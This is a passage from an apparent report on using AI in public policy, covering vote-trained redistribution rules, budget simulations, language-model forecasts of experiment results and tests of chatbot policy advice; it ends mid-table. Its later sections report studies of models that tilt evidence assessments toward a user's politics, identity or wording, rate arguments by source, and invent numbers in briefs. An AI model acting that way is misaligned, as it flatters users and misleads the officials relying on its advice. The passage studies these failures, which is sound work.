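Their experiment used an investment game for four people. In each of ten rounds, one player got 10 coins and the other three each got the same smaller sum, except in the equal version, where all four got 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

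Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while each poor player has 2 and contributes both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers compared their system with three standard rules, which would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
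| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player starts the round with 10 coins and finishes with 7.5, and so has a reason to contribute less next time. But if the rich player stops contributing, the others have much less to share. A popular rule has to be generous to the poor players while keeping the rich one contributing.

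Koster and colleagues recorded about 4,000 people playing and trained programs to imitate how they played and voted. The system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these programs. Next, 2,508 new players tried the system's rule and one of the standard rules, without knowing which was which, and voted on which to play again for money.

The system's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. It was similar to the liberal egalitarian rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When the poor players had only 2 coins each, it got 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to show which was more popular.

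The system also beat human designers. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees who would divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In a new group of players, 63.3% preferred the system's rule to the referees' decisions. The referees were too reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave the poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

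In another experiment that bears on the AI Economist, the researchers trained a second system on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, much like Zheng's workers. When players started with unequal sums, this system's rule gave most of the fund to the poor players. When real people played under it, the rich players quickly stopped contributing and everyone lost out, and 57.2% of voters preferred the rule trained on imitations of real people. When everyone started with the same sum, the two rules did about equally well. The assumption of rational self-interest therefore failed when players were unequal, which matters because inequality is the usual reason for redistributing income.

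The game is still very different from tax policy. The players were internet users in Britain and America who could win at most £8, and a random draw decided who was rich. People who believe they earned their money might vote differently.

### Simulating the government

Policy Priority Inference, a model by the economists Omar Guerrero and Gonzalo Castañeda, simulates officials instead of taxpayers. It estimates how a government's budget affects development indicators, such as poverty rates or access to clean water. Their 2020 paper, *Policy priority inference*, applies the model to Mexico, using 141 indicators from 2006 to 2016.

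In the model, a central government divides money among officials, each responsible for one indicator. An official can spend the money on the policy, which improves the official's reputation, or waste or steal some of it and risk a penalty. Officials do more of whatever paid off last time. The government then moves money towards the indicators furthest from their goals and away from officials whom it has caught wasting funds. In each period, an indicator either stays put or improves according to

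new value = old value + α × (goal − old value)

where α is a growth factor specific to that indicator. If an indicator is at 40, its goal is 60 and α is 0.1, a successful period takes it to 42. The chance of success rises with the money that the official uses properly. It also depends on recent progress in related indicators, which can help or hinder.

Guerrero and Castañeda adjusted the growth factors until the simulated indicators moved from their real values in 2006 to their real values in 2016 with realistic ups and downs. Because they tuned the model to match the past, that match is no evidence that it can forecast. A stronger test would be to tune it without the last few years of data and then try to forecast them. They also checked the model by using it to infer which issues the government had prioritised. Building statistical capacity came top and fighting organised crime came bottom,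 which they found consistent with observations by academics and commentators. This agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, since a commentator could probably have explained a different ranking too.

They then gave the model goals from Mexico's development plan for 2019–2024. On average, it would take more than ten years to reach the goals of this six-year plan, and nearly two years longer if the government stuck to its approved budget. The model put more than 10% of spending priority on climate action, compared with less than 1% in the budget. The comparison is rough, because the model covers only money that brings about change, while the budget also includes upkeep. Guerrero and Castañeda advise reading the results as a rough ranking of priorities. The model also assumes that existing programmes continue as they are, so it can suggest spending more on schools but not how to teach.

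Governments have nevertheless taken an interest. A later summary, *Government Expenditure and Sustainable Development Prioritization* (Guerrero and Castañeda, 2023), lists collaborations with Mexico, Colombia, Public Health Wales and Britain's Office for National Statistics. The newest application, *Human Capital Expenditure and Its Effectiveness on Multi-Program Coverage* (Guerrero, Guariso and colleagues, 2026), uses detailed spending data on 49 Mexican federal programmes. In a World Bank review of that paper, Singh and Tariq (2026) ran its code on a new computer and reproduced every table and chart. This shows that the published results come from the model, but not that the forecasts are right.

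### Language models as citizens

Researchers were already using language models to simulate people by 2023. For example, a researcher can ask a model to answer as a 40-year-old nurse with two children and a mortgage, and to say what she would do if her tax rose. The model can draw on what people have written about such choices, including motives like resentment or pride in a job, which Zheng's simulated workers lack. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses a population of language-model agents for mechanism design, the study of rules for self-interested people.

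Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the approach in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a model. The model predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier. But they describe several weaknesses that would matter for policy.

One problem is that simulated people are too alike. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and gets that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one below the opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. A tax often succeeds or fails because of a minority who respond unusually, such as the few who move abroad. A simulation in which everyone behaves alike would miss them.

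Models are also too agreeable, because companies train them to please users. In experiments, GPT-4 was more trusting than people, and it became even more trusting when told to be. If simulated taxpayers are as agreeable, the simulation will overstate how much money a new tax would raise. Even when a model gets the average right, it may do so for reasons no person would have, which leaves little basis for expecting it to be right about a different policy.

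These tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may play the number game more like people. The lack of evidence on untried policies is harder to fix. Researchers have mostly checked simulated people against well-studied groups and standard questions, but a ministry would most want to use them where no such check exists. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, add that results from large groups of interacting agents can be hard to reproduce, and that the agents can develop biases as a group. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulated people for pilot studies, in which finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. A ministry could use them this way to look for loopholes in a draft tax law, since its lawyers can check each suggestion.

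### Which policy is best?

Even a perfect simulation could not choose a policy without an objective. Consider a society of two people. Under policy A they earn 75 and 25, so total income is 100 and equality, by Zheng's measure, is 0.5. Under policy B they earn 48 and 32, so the total is 80 and equality is 0.8. Suppose a ministry scores policies by

score = (1 − w) × total income + w × 100 × equality

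where w is the weight on equality.

| Weight on equality (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 80 | A |
| 0.4 | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 70 | 80 | B |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so better data could not settle a disagreement between someone who favours 0.2 and someone who favours 0.6.

In the AI Economist, which tax did better also depended on the measure. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal income tax on weighted wellbeing, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

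An objective can weight people's incomes differently even when its formula shows no weights. In a society of two, equality times productivity always equals twice the poorer person's income. With four workers, it equals the sum of their coins after multiplying the poorest worker's by 2, the next by 4/3, the next by 2/3 and the richest worker's by 0. An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing to the score unless tax passes some of it on to the others. Some people would defend these weights as fair, but few would guess them from the objective's name, which suggests an even balance.

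Policy Priority Inference treats every indicator as equally important, so a topic with ten indicators counts for more than a topic with one. Its recommendations also depend heavily on which goals the government chooses, as Guerrero and Castañeda found when they used it to study how Mexico's federal government should share money among the states.

### When the measure improves and the aim suffers

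Ministries often have to score programmes by something easier to measure than what they care about. Such a proxy can be a good guide until a system starts to maximise it. Suppose a ministry wants people to have lasting jobs, but scores programmes by how many people are in work on the day of an annual survey. Training would put 3,000 people into lasting jobs. Paying firms to hire for the survey month would put 5,000 into work, but nearly all of them would soon be unemployed again. A system maximising the score would recommend the payments. The more options it searches, the more likely it is to find one that raises the score without helping anyone.

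This can happen without any AI. The probation reform in England and Wales would look like a success to anyone who counted how many offenders reoffended but not how many new crimes they committed.

Goals that are too easy can cause the same problem. Colombia set some of its 2030 targets by projecting past trends. Castañeda, Guerrero and Ruiz (2024), in *How Likely Are We to Achieve the SDGs at the Current Pace?*, warn that a country can meet such targets while falling short of the real purpose of the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' aims for 2030. A budget system that treats a goal as achieved once its target is met would then move money elsewhere too soon.

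The AI Economist's equality-times-productivity score counts coins but not the labour that earned them, so a tax that led everyone to work to exhaustion for a few more coins would score higher. The other objective avoids this by subtracting labour from wellbeing. Ministries can catch some of these failures by tracking outcomes the system was not trying to improve, such as how many people still have their jobs a year later.

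### Who should set the weights?

One answer is that elected officials should set the goal's weights before the system runs. Voters can remove officials whose priorities they dislike, and officials can balance one policy against the rest of the budget. The timing matters because a minister who sees the results first can try different weights until the system recommends the policy the minister already wanted.

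When politicians leave their goals vague, the people who build the model end up choosing some of them. Mexican law requires each new government to publish a development plan, but only 67 of the 234 objectives in the 2019–2024 plan had a measurable indicator with a target. Guerrero and Castañeda had to fill the gaps, mostly by assuming that an indicator without a target should grow at the average rate planned for others on the same topic.

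The other answer is to ask the public. Koster and colleagues argue that a vote means the objective need not be chosen by AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative. Their players had also tried both rules before voting, which few voters can do with a tax. But a majority can vote to exploit a minority, and a system trained to win votes could become very good at finding ways to do so. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building protection for minorities into the objective, much as constitutions protect them. They also reject "AI government" and would leave elected representatives to put policies into effect.

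Deliberation is a slower way to ask people what they want. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot hear evidence and argue before they vote. They can discover that a proposed measure misses what they care about, which a vote between two finished policies would not reveal. But an assembly is small, and nobody can vote its members out if its advice turns out badly.

The two answers are compatible, because an assembly could recommend weights and a minister could adopt or change them in public before anyone runs the system. The system could also report the weight at which its recommendation would change. In the two-person society, those choosing w would need to agree only on whether it should be above or below 0.4.

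## How accurately can AI systems forecast what a policy will do?

Once a ministry has chosen an objective, it still has to predict how far each policy would advance that objective. Researchers can test AI systems on this kind of prediction because many economists now publish their experiment plans before anyone knows the results. The researchers give a plan to a language model, ask it to predict the treatment effects, and score its predictions when the results come out.

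### Forecasting experiments from their plans

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. The experiments included an AI maths tutor in Sierra Leone, online buddies for job seekers, and rewards for using less electricity at peak times. One model drafted questions from each experiment's plan and another reviewed them, and neither could see the results. Each question named an intervention, an outcome and a group of people. One asked how many percentage points a change in an online shop's pricing would add to the share of visitors who bought something.

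The initial set had 14,103 questions from 39 papers. Most did not correspond to any single number in the finished papers, and after further checks Vivalt kept 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

The main risk in such a test is that a model's training data already contains the answers. Vivalt used only papers that first appeared in 2026, and scored each model only on papers released after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. The models could not search the web. Vivalt also dropped any paper whose findings had appeared earlier, for example in a seminar abstract, slides or a news story.

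Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none from the 39 papers but some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded, so the check could catch leaks. Vivalt then removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best. The models still did better on the rest than a simple guess based on the average effect, which would be surprising if leaked results explained their accuracy.

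### How large are the errors?

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, so about half of its forecasts were closer than that to the reported effect. On a test where one SD is 10 points, an error of that size is about half a point. But most of the effects were small, so a crude guess would also have come close. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers gives a median error of 0.082 SD.

The mean squared error penalises large misses more heavily. Its square root is a typical error in SDs.

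| Forecast, on the same 21 papers | Mean squared error | Typical (root mean square) error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.15 SD |
| GPT-5.1, the oldest model tested | 0.030 | 0.17 SD |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.19 SD |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.20 SD |

Astra's squared error was about 39% lower than that of the average-based guess. The improvement is smaller in SDs, where the typical error fell by about 22%. Always guessing zero is wrong by the whole effect, so the bottom row also gives the typical effect size. A typical error of 0.15 SD is large compared with a typical effect of 0.20 SD, and could easily make a useful programme look useless.

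Astra's forecasts were usually very close and occasionally far off, and a few papers account for much of the total error. If the errors followed a bell curve, a typical error of 0.15 SD would imply a median error of about 0.10 SD, nearly twice the actual median.

Part of the measured error comes from chance error in the experiments' own results. Vivalt could subtract that chance error for 19 of the 21 papers. Astra's mean squared error then fell to 0.0145, a typical error of 0.12 SD, and its advantage over the average-based guess grew to 55%.

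Forecasts based on earlier trials of the same kind of programme are a better benchmark than a guess that ignores what each programme does, because that guess is easy to beat. For example, other studies of cash grants could be used to predict how a new grant will affect school enrolment. Vivalt made forecasts of this kind for an older collection of development studies, predicting each study's result from similar studies in the collection. After an adjustment for the larger effects in the older studies, the mean squared error was 0.035, compared with Astra's 0.021. The gap is large, but the two sets of studies differ, and a gap of this size could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

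The 862 questions also make the test look bigger than it is, because 594 of them come from two studies, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one on how nursing homes treat applicants of different races. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, so these two cannot dominate the results. However, the plans for both studies included findings from pilots, which gave the models a head start. Without the papers that had pilot findings, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average-based guess, so its advantage was about the same.

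Most of the improvement between models came early. On these 21 papers, the five models newer than GPT-5.1 all had mean squared errors between 0.021 and 0.024. Better models may reduce the error further, but some of it comes from chance, which no model could predict.

### Forecasts of uncertainty

For each effect, the models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1's ranges contained only 65.3%, so they were too narrow.

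Where the models gave wider ranges, their forecasts also tended to be further from the results, so a ministry could use the width of the range to decide which proposals most need a trial. A forecaster could get 80% right by giving the same wide range every time, but those ranges would not show which forecasts were more reliable. The models' answers were also stable. When Vivalt put identical requests to Astra a second time, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.99.

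### Survey experiments

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 survey experiments in the United States. As the economist Steve Bickley describes the method, GPT-4 estimated how imaginary respondents would answer after reading each message. The predicted treatment effect was the difference between the answers to two messages.

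GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects from almost 120,000 participants, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training ended. But the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation does not reveal this error, because doubling every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose two leaflets would raise vaccination by 2 and 4 points, and GPT-4 predicts 4 and 8. A health ministry would choose the right leaflet, but if it needed a 6-point gain to justify the cost, it would pay for a campaign that wasn't worth it.

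The ministry can't correct the forecasts by halving them all, because the amount of exaggeration varies. The newer models Vivalt tested needed much less correction. For Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra, each extra 0.10 SD in the forecast went with about 0.09 SD more in the reported effect. But Vivalt asked these models for the effect directly instead of having them imitate participants, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models.

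GPT-4's forecasts correlated less closely with the actual results in a second set of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Experts' pooled forecasts were no better than GPT-4's on these studies. Megastudies resemble a ministry's problem more closely than typical survey experiments do, because a ministry usually has to choose among many versions of a policy.

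*Simulating Public Opinion* describes a similar test on 319 published field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and on those outside Western countries. Its training data may have included reports of some of these experiments. The weaker results outside the West give governments there a reason to be cautious, as does the fact that the same policy can have different effects in different places.

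### Five policy changes at Weibo

Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users add fact-checking notes to other people's posts. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict what followed five changes Weibo made to this system between November 2023 and October 2025. One change was to pay 5 to 50 yuan for eligible notes that Weibo approved.

The models received a description of each change and up to 90 days of earlier data. They then predicted whether each of four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same over the first two weeks, and again over days 29 to 90. "About the same" meant within 20% of a statistical projection from the earlier data. There were 40 questions in all.

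Astra answered 66.7% of the questions correctly, and the other three models scored between 39% and 53%. Twelve people who knew the system and saw the same material averaged 50.0%. Answering "rise" every time would have scored 40%.

Astra's lead over the human forecasters is impressive, but it may exaggerate how much better Astra forecasts. The 40 questions come from only five events, and the measures often moved together, so lucky guesses about one or two events could account for much of the lead. All five events took place before Astra's training data ended, so it may have read about what followed. The human score is the average of 12 individual scores, and a majority vote among the 12 might have done better.

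Fan and colleagues also used the models to set up simulations of daily activity after each change. These forecasts barely tracked the real ups and downs, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. Weibo could perhaps have used Astra to guess whether submissions would rise, but not to plan how many reviewers it would need each day.

### What the tests leave out

None of this research shows how well AI systems forecast national reforms. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with, 37 used some form of random assignment, and governments rarely assign taxes or pension rules at random. The other two papers, on school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits, are the closest to ordinary legislation, but two cases are far too few to judge forecasting accuracy. The Weibo changes applied to a whole platform at once, but Fan and colleagues cannot rule out that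 other events caused what followed.

A forecast of a trial may also be too optimistic about the government programme that follows. Vivalt and Coville (2023) point out in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* that pilots run by charities often have larger effects, and that programmes often do worse when they are expanded. An AI system could predict the results of a trial in 50 schools perfectly and still mislead a minister who wants to run the programme in 5,000.

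Vivalt's questions also largely omit side effects. They came from the researchers' plans, so models didn't have to forecast outcomes that nobody had thought to measure. The Weibo payments illustrate why this matters. Submissions rose after the payments began, but between one and three months later, an index of how much readers engaged with each note was more than 20% below its projected level. Someone who asked only about the number of notes would have missed the shortfall in engagement.

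The tests also cover fairly short periods. The longest forecasts in the Weibo test were for 90 days. In Vivalt's experiments, researchers could report only what they had measured by 2026, and they had registered their plans for some of the experiments that same year. Nobody can yet score a language model's forecast of how a change in the school curriculum will affect earnings in 2050.

Finally, most policy proposals are much vaguer than the plan of an experiment, which typically specifies who gets what, for how long, and how researchers will measure the result. Vivalt favoured experiments with detailed plans and found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, although other differences between the studies could explain this. An official with a one-line idea for reducing youth unemployment could ask a chatbot to fill in the details, but the forecast would then apply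 to the chatbot's version of the policy, which may not be what the government does.

### Why the highest forecast tends to disappoint

Ministries would often use forecasts to compare policies and pick the best. Even if the forecasts are right on average, the chosen policy will usually do worse than predicted, because picking the highest forecast favours policies whose forecasts are too high as well as policies that are good.

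Suppose a ministry has ten school programmes to choose from. Their true effects average 0.10 SD and vary around that with an SD of 0.10. Each forecast is the true effect plus an unrelated error, which also has an SD of 0.10. If effects and errors both follow bell curves, the highest of the ten forecasts will be about 0.32 SD on average. The best guess for the true effect of that programme is

expected effect = average effect + k × (forecast − average effect)

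where

k = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

and the variance is the SD squared. Here k is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or one half, so the expected effect is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.21 SD. The forecasts were still worth having, because the chosen programme is twice as good as an average one. But a ministry that budgeted for 0.32 SD would get only two-thirds of what it expected.

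With more options to choose from, the ministry would get a better programme, but that programme would fall further short of its forecast. If an AI system generated and forecast 1,000 programmes of this kind, the highest forecast would average about 0.56 SD and the true effect of that programme about 0.33 SD.

The remedy is to pull extreme forecasts towards the average before using them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) recommends this for human forecasts. Good forecasters already do it unprompted, and Vivalt's results suggest that recent models nearly do, since their higher forecasts needed only a small discount. If a ministry's forecasts were that good, the policy it chose would on average fall only slightly short of its forecast. But that result comes from pooling very different experiments, whereas a ministry usually compares versions of one policy, whose true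 effects may be close together. If they are, the differences between the forecasts could be mostly error, which would call for a much larger discount.

A ministry that can test several options might include a programme with a modest average forecast but a wide range, since it can drop the programme if the trial fails and expand it if the trial succeeds. In Vivalt's data, ranking by the top end of the range instead of the average would change between 21% and 40% of the choices in the top tenth. This ranking is sensible for choosing trial candidates, but it favours programmes with uncertain effects, so it is a bad way to choose a policy for immediate national use.

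### Better than an official's guess?

Vivalt accepts that randomised trials may remain the gold standard, but argues that where officials have no trial to go on, AI forecasts need only be better than human ones. Such cases are common. In an earlier talk, *Forecasting research results*, Vivalt noted that there is plenty of evidence on cash grants and school meals but much less on most other things people care about.

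Officials' own guesses are probably easy to improve on. Vivalt and Coville surveyed government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops on evaluating policy run by two development banks. The officials expected programmes to have larger effects than the researchers did, and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups also changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad. The officials at these workshops were probably more interested in evidence than most of their colleagues.

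DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. These forecasters also overestimated effects on average, and the most confident tended to be less accurate. Vivalt's models had smaller errors when they gave narrower ranges, so their confidence was a better guide to accuracy.

Economists can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of empty wallets and 66% of those containing about $94. People actually returned 39% and 66%. When Evans and colleagues used human forecasts from many studies to choose the better of two policies, only some ways of combining the forecasts did better than choosing at random.

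A minister can ask many people for forecasts instead of relying on one official's hunch. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that the average of many people's forecasts was a good guide to the actual effects. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. A ministry could email 20 economists and average their answers within a week. An AI forecast should have to beat that average, but Vivalt did not ask any people the same questions.

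The evidence from other tests is encouraging but indirect. GPT-4 roughly matched pooled human forecasts on the survey experiments, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Its forecasts combined with people's were more accurate than either alone, so a ministry may not have to choose between them. Vivalt cites evidence that AI models have caught up with the best human forecasters on world events. However, forecasting a policy's effect requires estimating what would have happened under a different policy, which forecasting an election doesn't.

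Vivalt's argument is weakest when extended to policies that have not been tested in a trial. Every question in the study had an answer because someone had been able to run an experiment. Untested policies are often too large, too slow or too controversial to randomise, and nobody has measured how accurately AI systems forecast their effects. Officials may also have an advantage in forecasting these, such as knowing that the local offices meant to run a scheme are already short of staff. A current model's forecast is probably better than an official's guess for a small, well-specified programme, but neither the model nor the official has a relevant record for a national pension reform.

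The benefit also depends on whether officials consider a forecast's range as well as its central estimate. People in Vivalt and Coville's experiment paid too little attention to how precise a result was. An official who ignores the range will treat a forecast of 0.20 SD, give or take 0.05, much like one of 0.20 SD, give or take 0.40, even though the first might justify going ahead and the second is a reason to run a trial. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw an equivalent range. An AI forecast has no sample size, so the system's designers could instead show how far off it had been on similar past questions.

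Vivalt recommends running trials where forecasts are most uncertain and the result could change a decision. A government that stopped running trials because forecasts were good would save money at first, but it would also stop producing the results needed to check the next system's forecasts.

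## How reliable is policy advice written by chatbots?

An official who asks a chatbot for advice usually wants more than a forecast. A briefing or a list of options can't be checked against a single right answer from an experiment, so researchers test parts of the job instead. Some have asked experts to rate a model's recommendations, and others have changed irrelevant details of a question to see whether the advice changes.

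### What experts thought of the recommendations

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, collected 110 official reports on British care homes and child protection and on American foster care. The reports describe what agencies did well or badly and recommend improvements. Two people went through each report and extracted its recommendations, about 490 in total, along with the evidence for each. These form a test called PubRec-Bench, in which a language model sees only the evidence and writes its own recommendation.

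The researchers tested GPT-4o, Command R+ and a small version of Llama 3, all of which are now old. Five experts with experience of government policymaking rated 240 of GPT-4o's recommendations from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). When GPT-4o had only instructions and evidence, it averaged about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the original recommendation. The experts judged that an agency could put about 60% of its recommendations into practice. Adding a worked example to the prompt made the results slightly worse.

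These are good marks, but the experts did not rate the original recommendations on the same scale, so nobody knows whether those would have scored higher or lower than 60%. The researchers had also done some of the hardest work for the model by selecting a few hundred words of relevant evidence from reports many times as long.

An actionable recommendation need not be effective. One of the human recommendations in the collection calls for a seven-minute briefing to help staff act on "gut feelings and professional curiosity". An agency could easily write one, but this wouldn't show that children were safer. Actionable advice can also be bad. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) described a test in which a model advised against adopting Britain's rules for compensating victims of infected blood. It recommended sending the rules back for revision, with an impact assessment, a budget and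 a plan for monitoring progress. Officials could have done all of this, but many victims had already waited decades, and the School considered the advice politically unrealistic.

### How well do models read research?

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, tested how well AI systems could check claims against policy reports. The systems had to sort the claims into six categories of truthfulness, which separated unsupported claims from partly inaccurate ones, for example. They classified between 48% and 54% of the claims correctly, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

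Mistaking a partly inaccurate claim for an unsupported one also counts as an error, so this does not mean that half of what a chatbot says about a report is false. Such distinctions still matter in a briefing, where "the report found" and "the report's findings suggest" can justify very different decisions. The systems were basic configurations, and the researchers recommend trying newer reasoning models, which may do much better.

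Chatbots also make mistakes when they write policy briefs. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on tasks involved in turning scientific papers into briefs, using 85 briefs by the papers' own authors as the standard. In examples that experts reviewed, models left out important findings, invented numbers and causal claims, and made vague recommendations. Extra training on 639 examples helped a fairly small model, Gemma-27B, outperform the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so a ministry might get better briefs from a specialised model than from a bigger one.

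Models may also be least reliable where research is most useful to officials, which is when the findings are counter-intuitive. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published findings in economics and social science, and reports that they systematically fail on the counter-intuitive ones.

In early 2024, the British government compared an AI-assisted evidence review with a human-only one. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* describes the two reviews, both on how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the other took 117.75, a saving of 23%, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025). But the first draft of the AI-assisted review was less fluent and needed more revision. With only one review of each kind, the differences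 could have come from the researchers rather than the tools, and the tools have improved greatly since.

More recent comparisons also support using AI for early or limited tasks. Avis (2026) tried AI research tools on 19 pieces of work for development and diplomacy officials, and found the tools promising in the early stages but limited on complex questions. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis of public opinion recovered many of the main themes in authoritative human reports, but the reliability of its summaries remained a concern.

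### Two emails and two verdicts

An official can catch an invented number by looking it up. It is harder to notice when a chatbot would have given a different minister the opposite advice, because both answers may contain only true statements.

Marsh describes one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, in which an imaginary policy analyst preparing for a hearing on AI regulation in the German parliament asked a chatbot to answer two emails. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and Merz's office that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It expressed medium confidence both times.

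The emails differed in more than the politician's name. Esken's included a concern that big companies would entrench their power without strong rules, while Merz's included a concern about the cost of complying with them. The prompt also told the chatbot to be "maximally helpful" to each recipient. The test therefore can't show which of these cues changed the verdict. Marsh stresses that the tests were small and the pattern was not universal. Similar changes sometimes had no such effect, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the request assumed a particular view.

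The likely mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which models can learn when companies train them on people's ratings of their answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the user's identity and opinions. In the study, 13 models commented on 450 invented policy events, each with evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts described the user as a particular political type, some added an opinionated message, and some did both. A panel of other language models judged the replies.

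| What the model knew about the user | Replies that left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Political type | 20% |
| Opinion | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

Describing the user was enough to move all 13 models towards the views they associated with that type of person. The replies often still looked balanced, which would make the slant harder for a user to notice. The models that responded most to the user's type tended to respond least to a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 even leaned away from the user's opinion, so a test that used only opinions would have missed how strongly it responded to identity. The judges' average scores agreed only moderately with human ratings in a check of 100 replies.

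Marsh found that some guides for officials recommend telling the chatbot which minister a paper is for. That may improve the tone and format, but it also reveals the minister's politics to the chatbot.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on contentious issues such as immigration and climate policy. They asked pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answers, where the rate was 20.9%. When the closed models answered in prose, as they would for an official, the rate was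 1.2%.

Building a political assumption into the question moved answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for changing the terms. Stating the user's politics also affected answers, with a gap between liberal and conservative users of 0.61 points for Haiku and 0.68 for Luna. These are substantial shifts for recent models, although the study did not include the strongest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. Many of the questions were also about values, where adapting to the user is less serious than changing an assessment of the evidence.

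Most of this research tests a single question and answer, but ministers may talk to a chatbot for much longer. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, usually going back and forth four or five times. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. After such a conversation, a minister could have a more polished version of the original idea but little sense of its flaws. The Institute for Government worries that ministers will become too attached to superficial points from chatbots, making it harder for officials to give them good advice.

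### Judging an argument by its source

AlgorithmWatch also asked a chatbot to rate an argument that climate policy should include nuclear power. The chatbot rated it 0.78 out of 1 when the stated source was KOF, an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot explained that such an argument was highly implausible coming from the foundation. Many people would instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. Marsh calls the chatbot's pattern "coherence bias".

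In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Michele Loi of the University of Milan, who worked with Marsh, gives more detail about the research behind this test, which included 26 trial runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Each run normally presented the same argument seven times in one conversation, with different sources, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones. In eight runs the ratings didn't change. In another, the rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limits on public borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a politician known for opposing such a change.

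Loi then ran a larger test, registering the design in advance and requesting each rating separately. It produced 2,976 ratings of six arguments, including these average ratings by GPT-6 Sol for two arguments about American AI policy:

| Argument | From CODEPINK, an anti-war group | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
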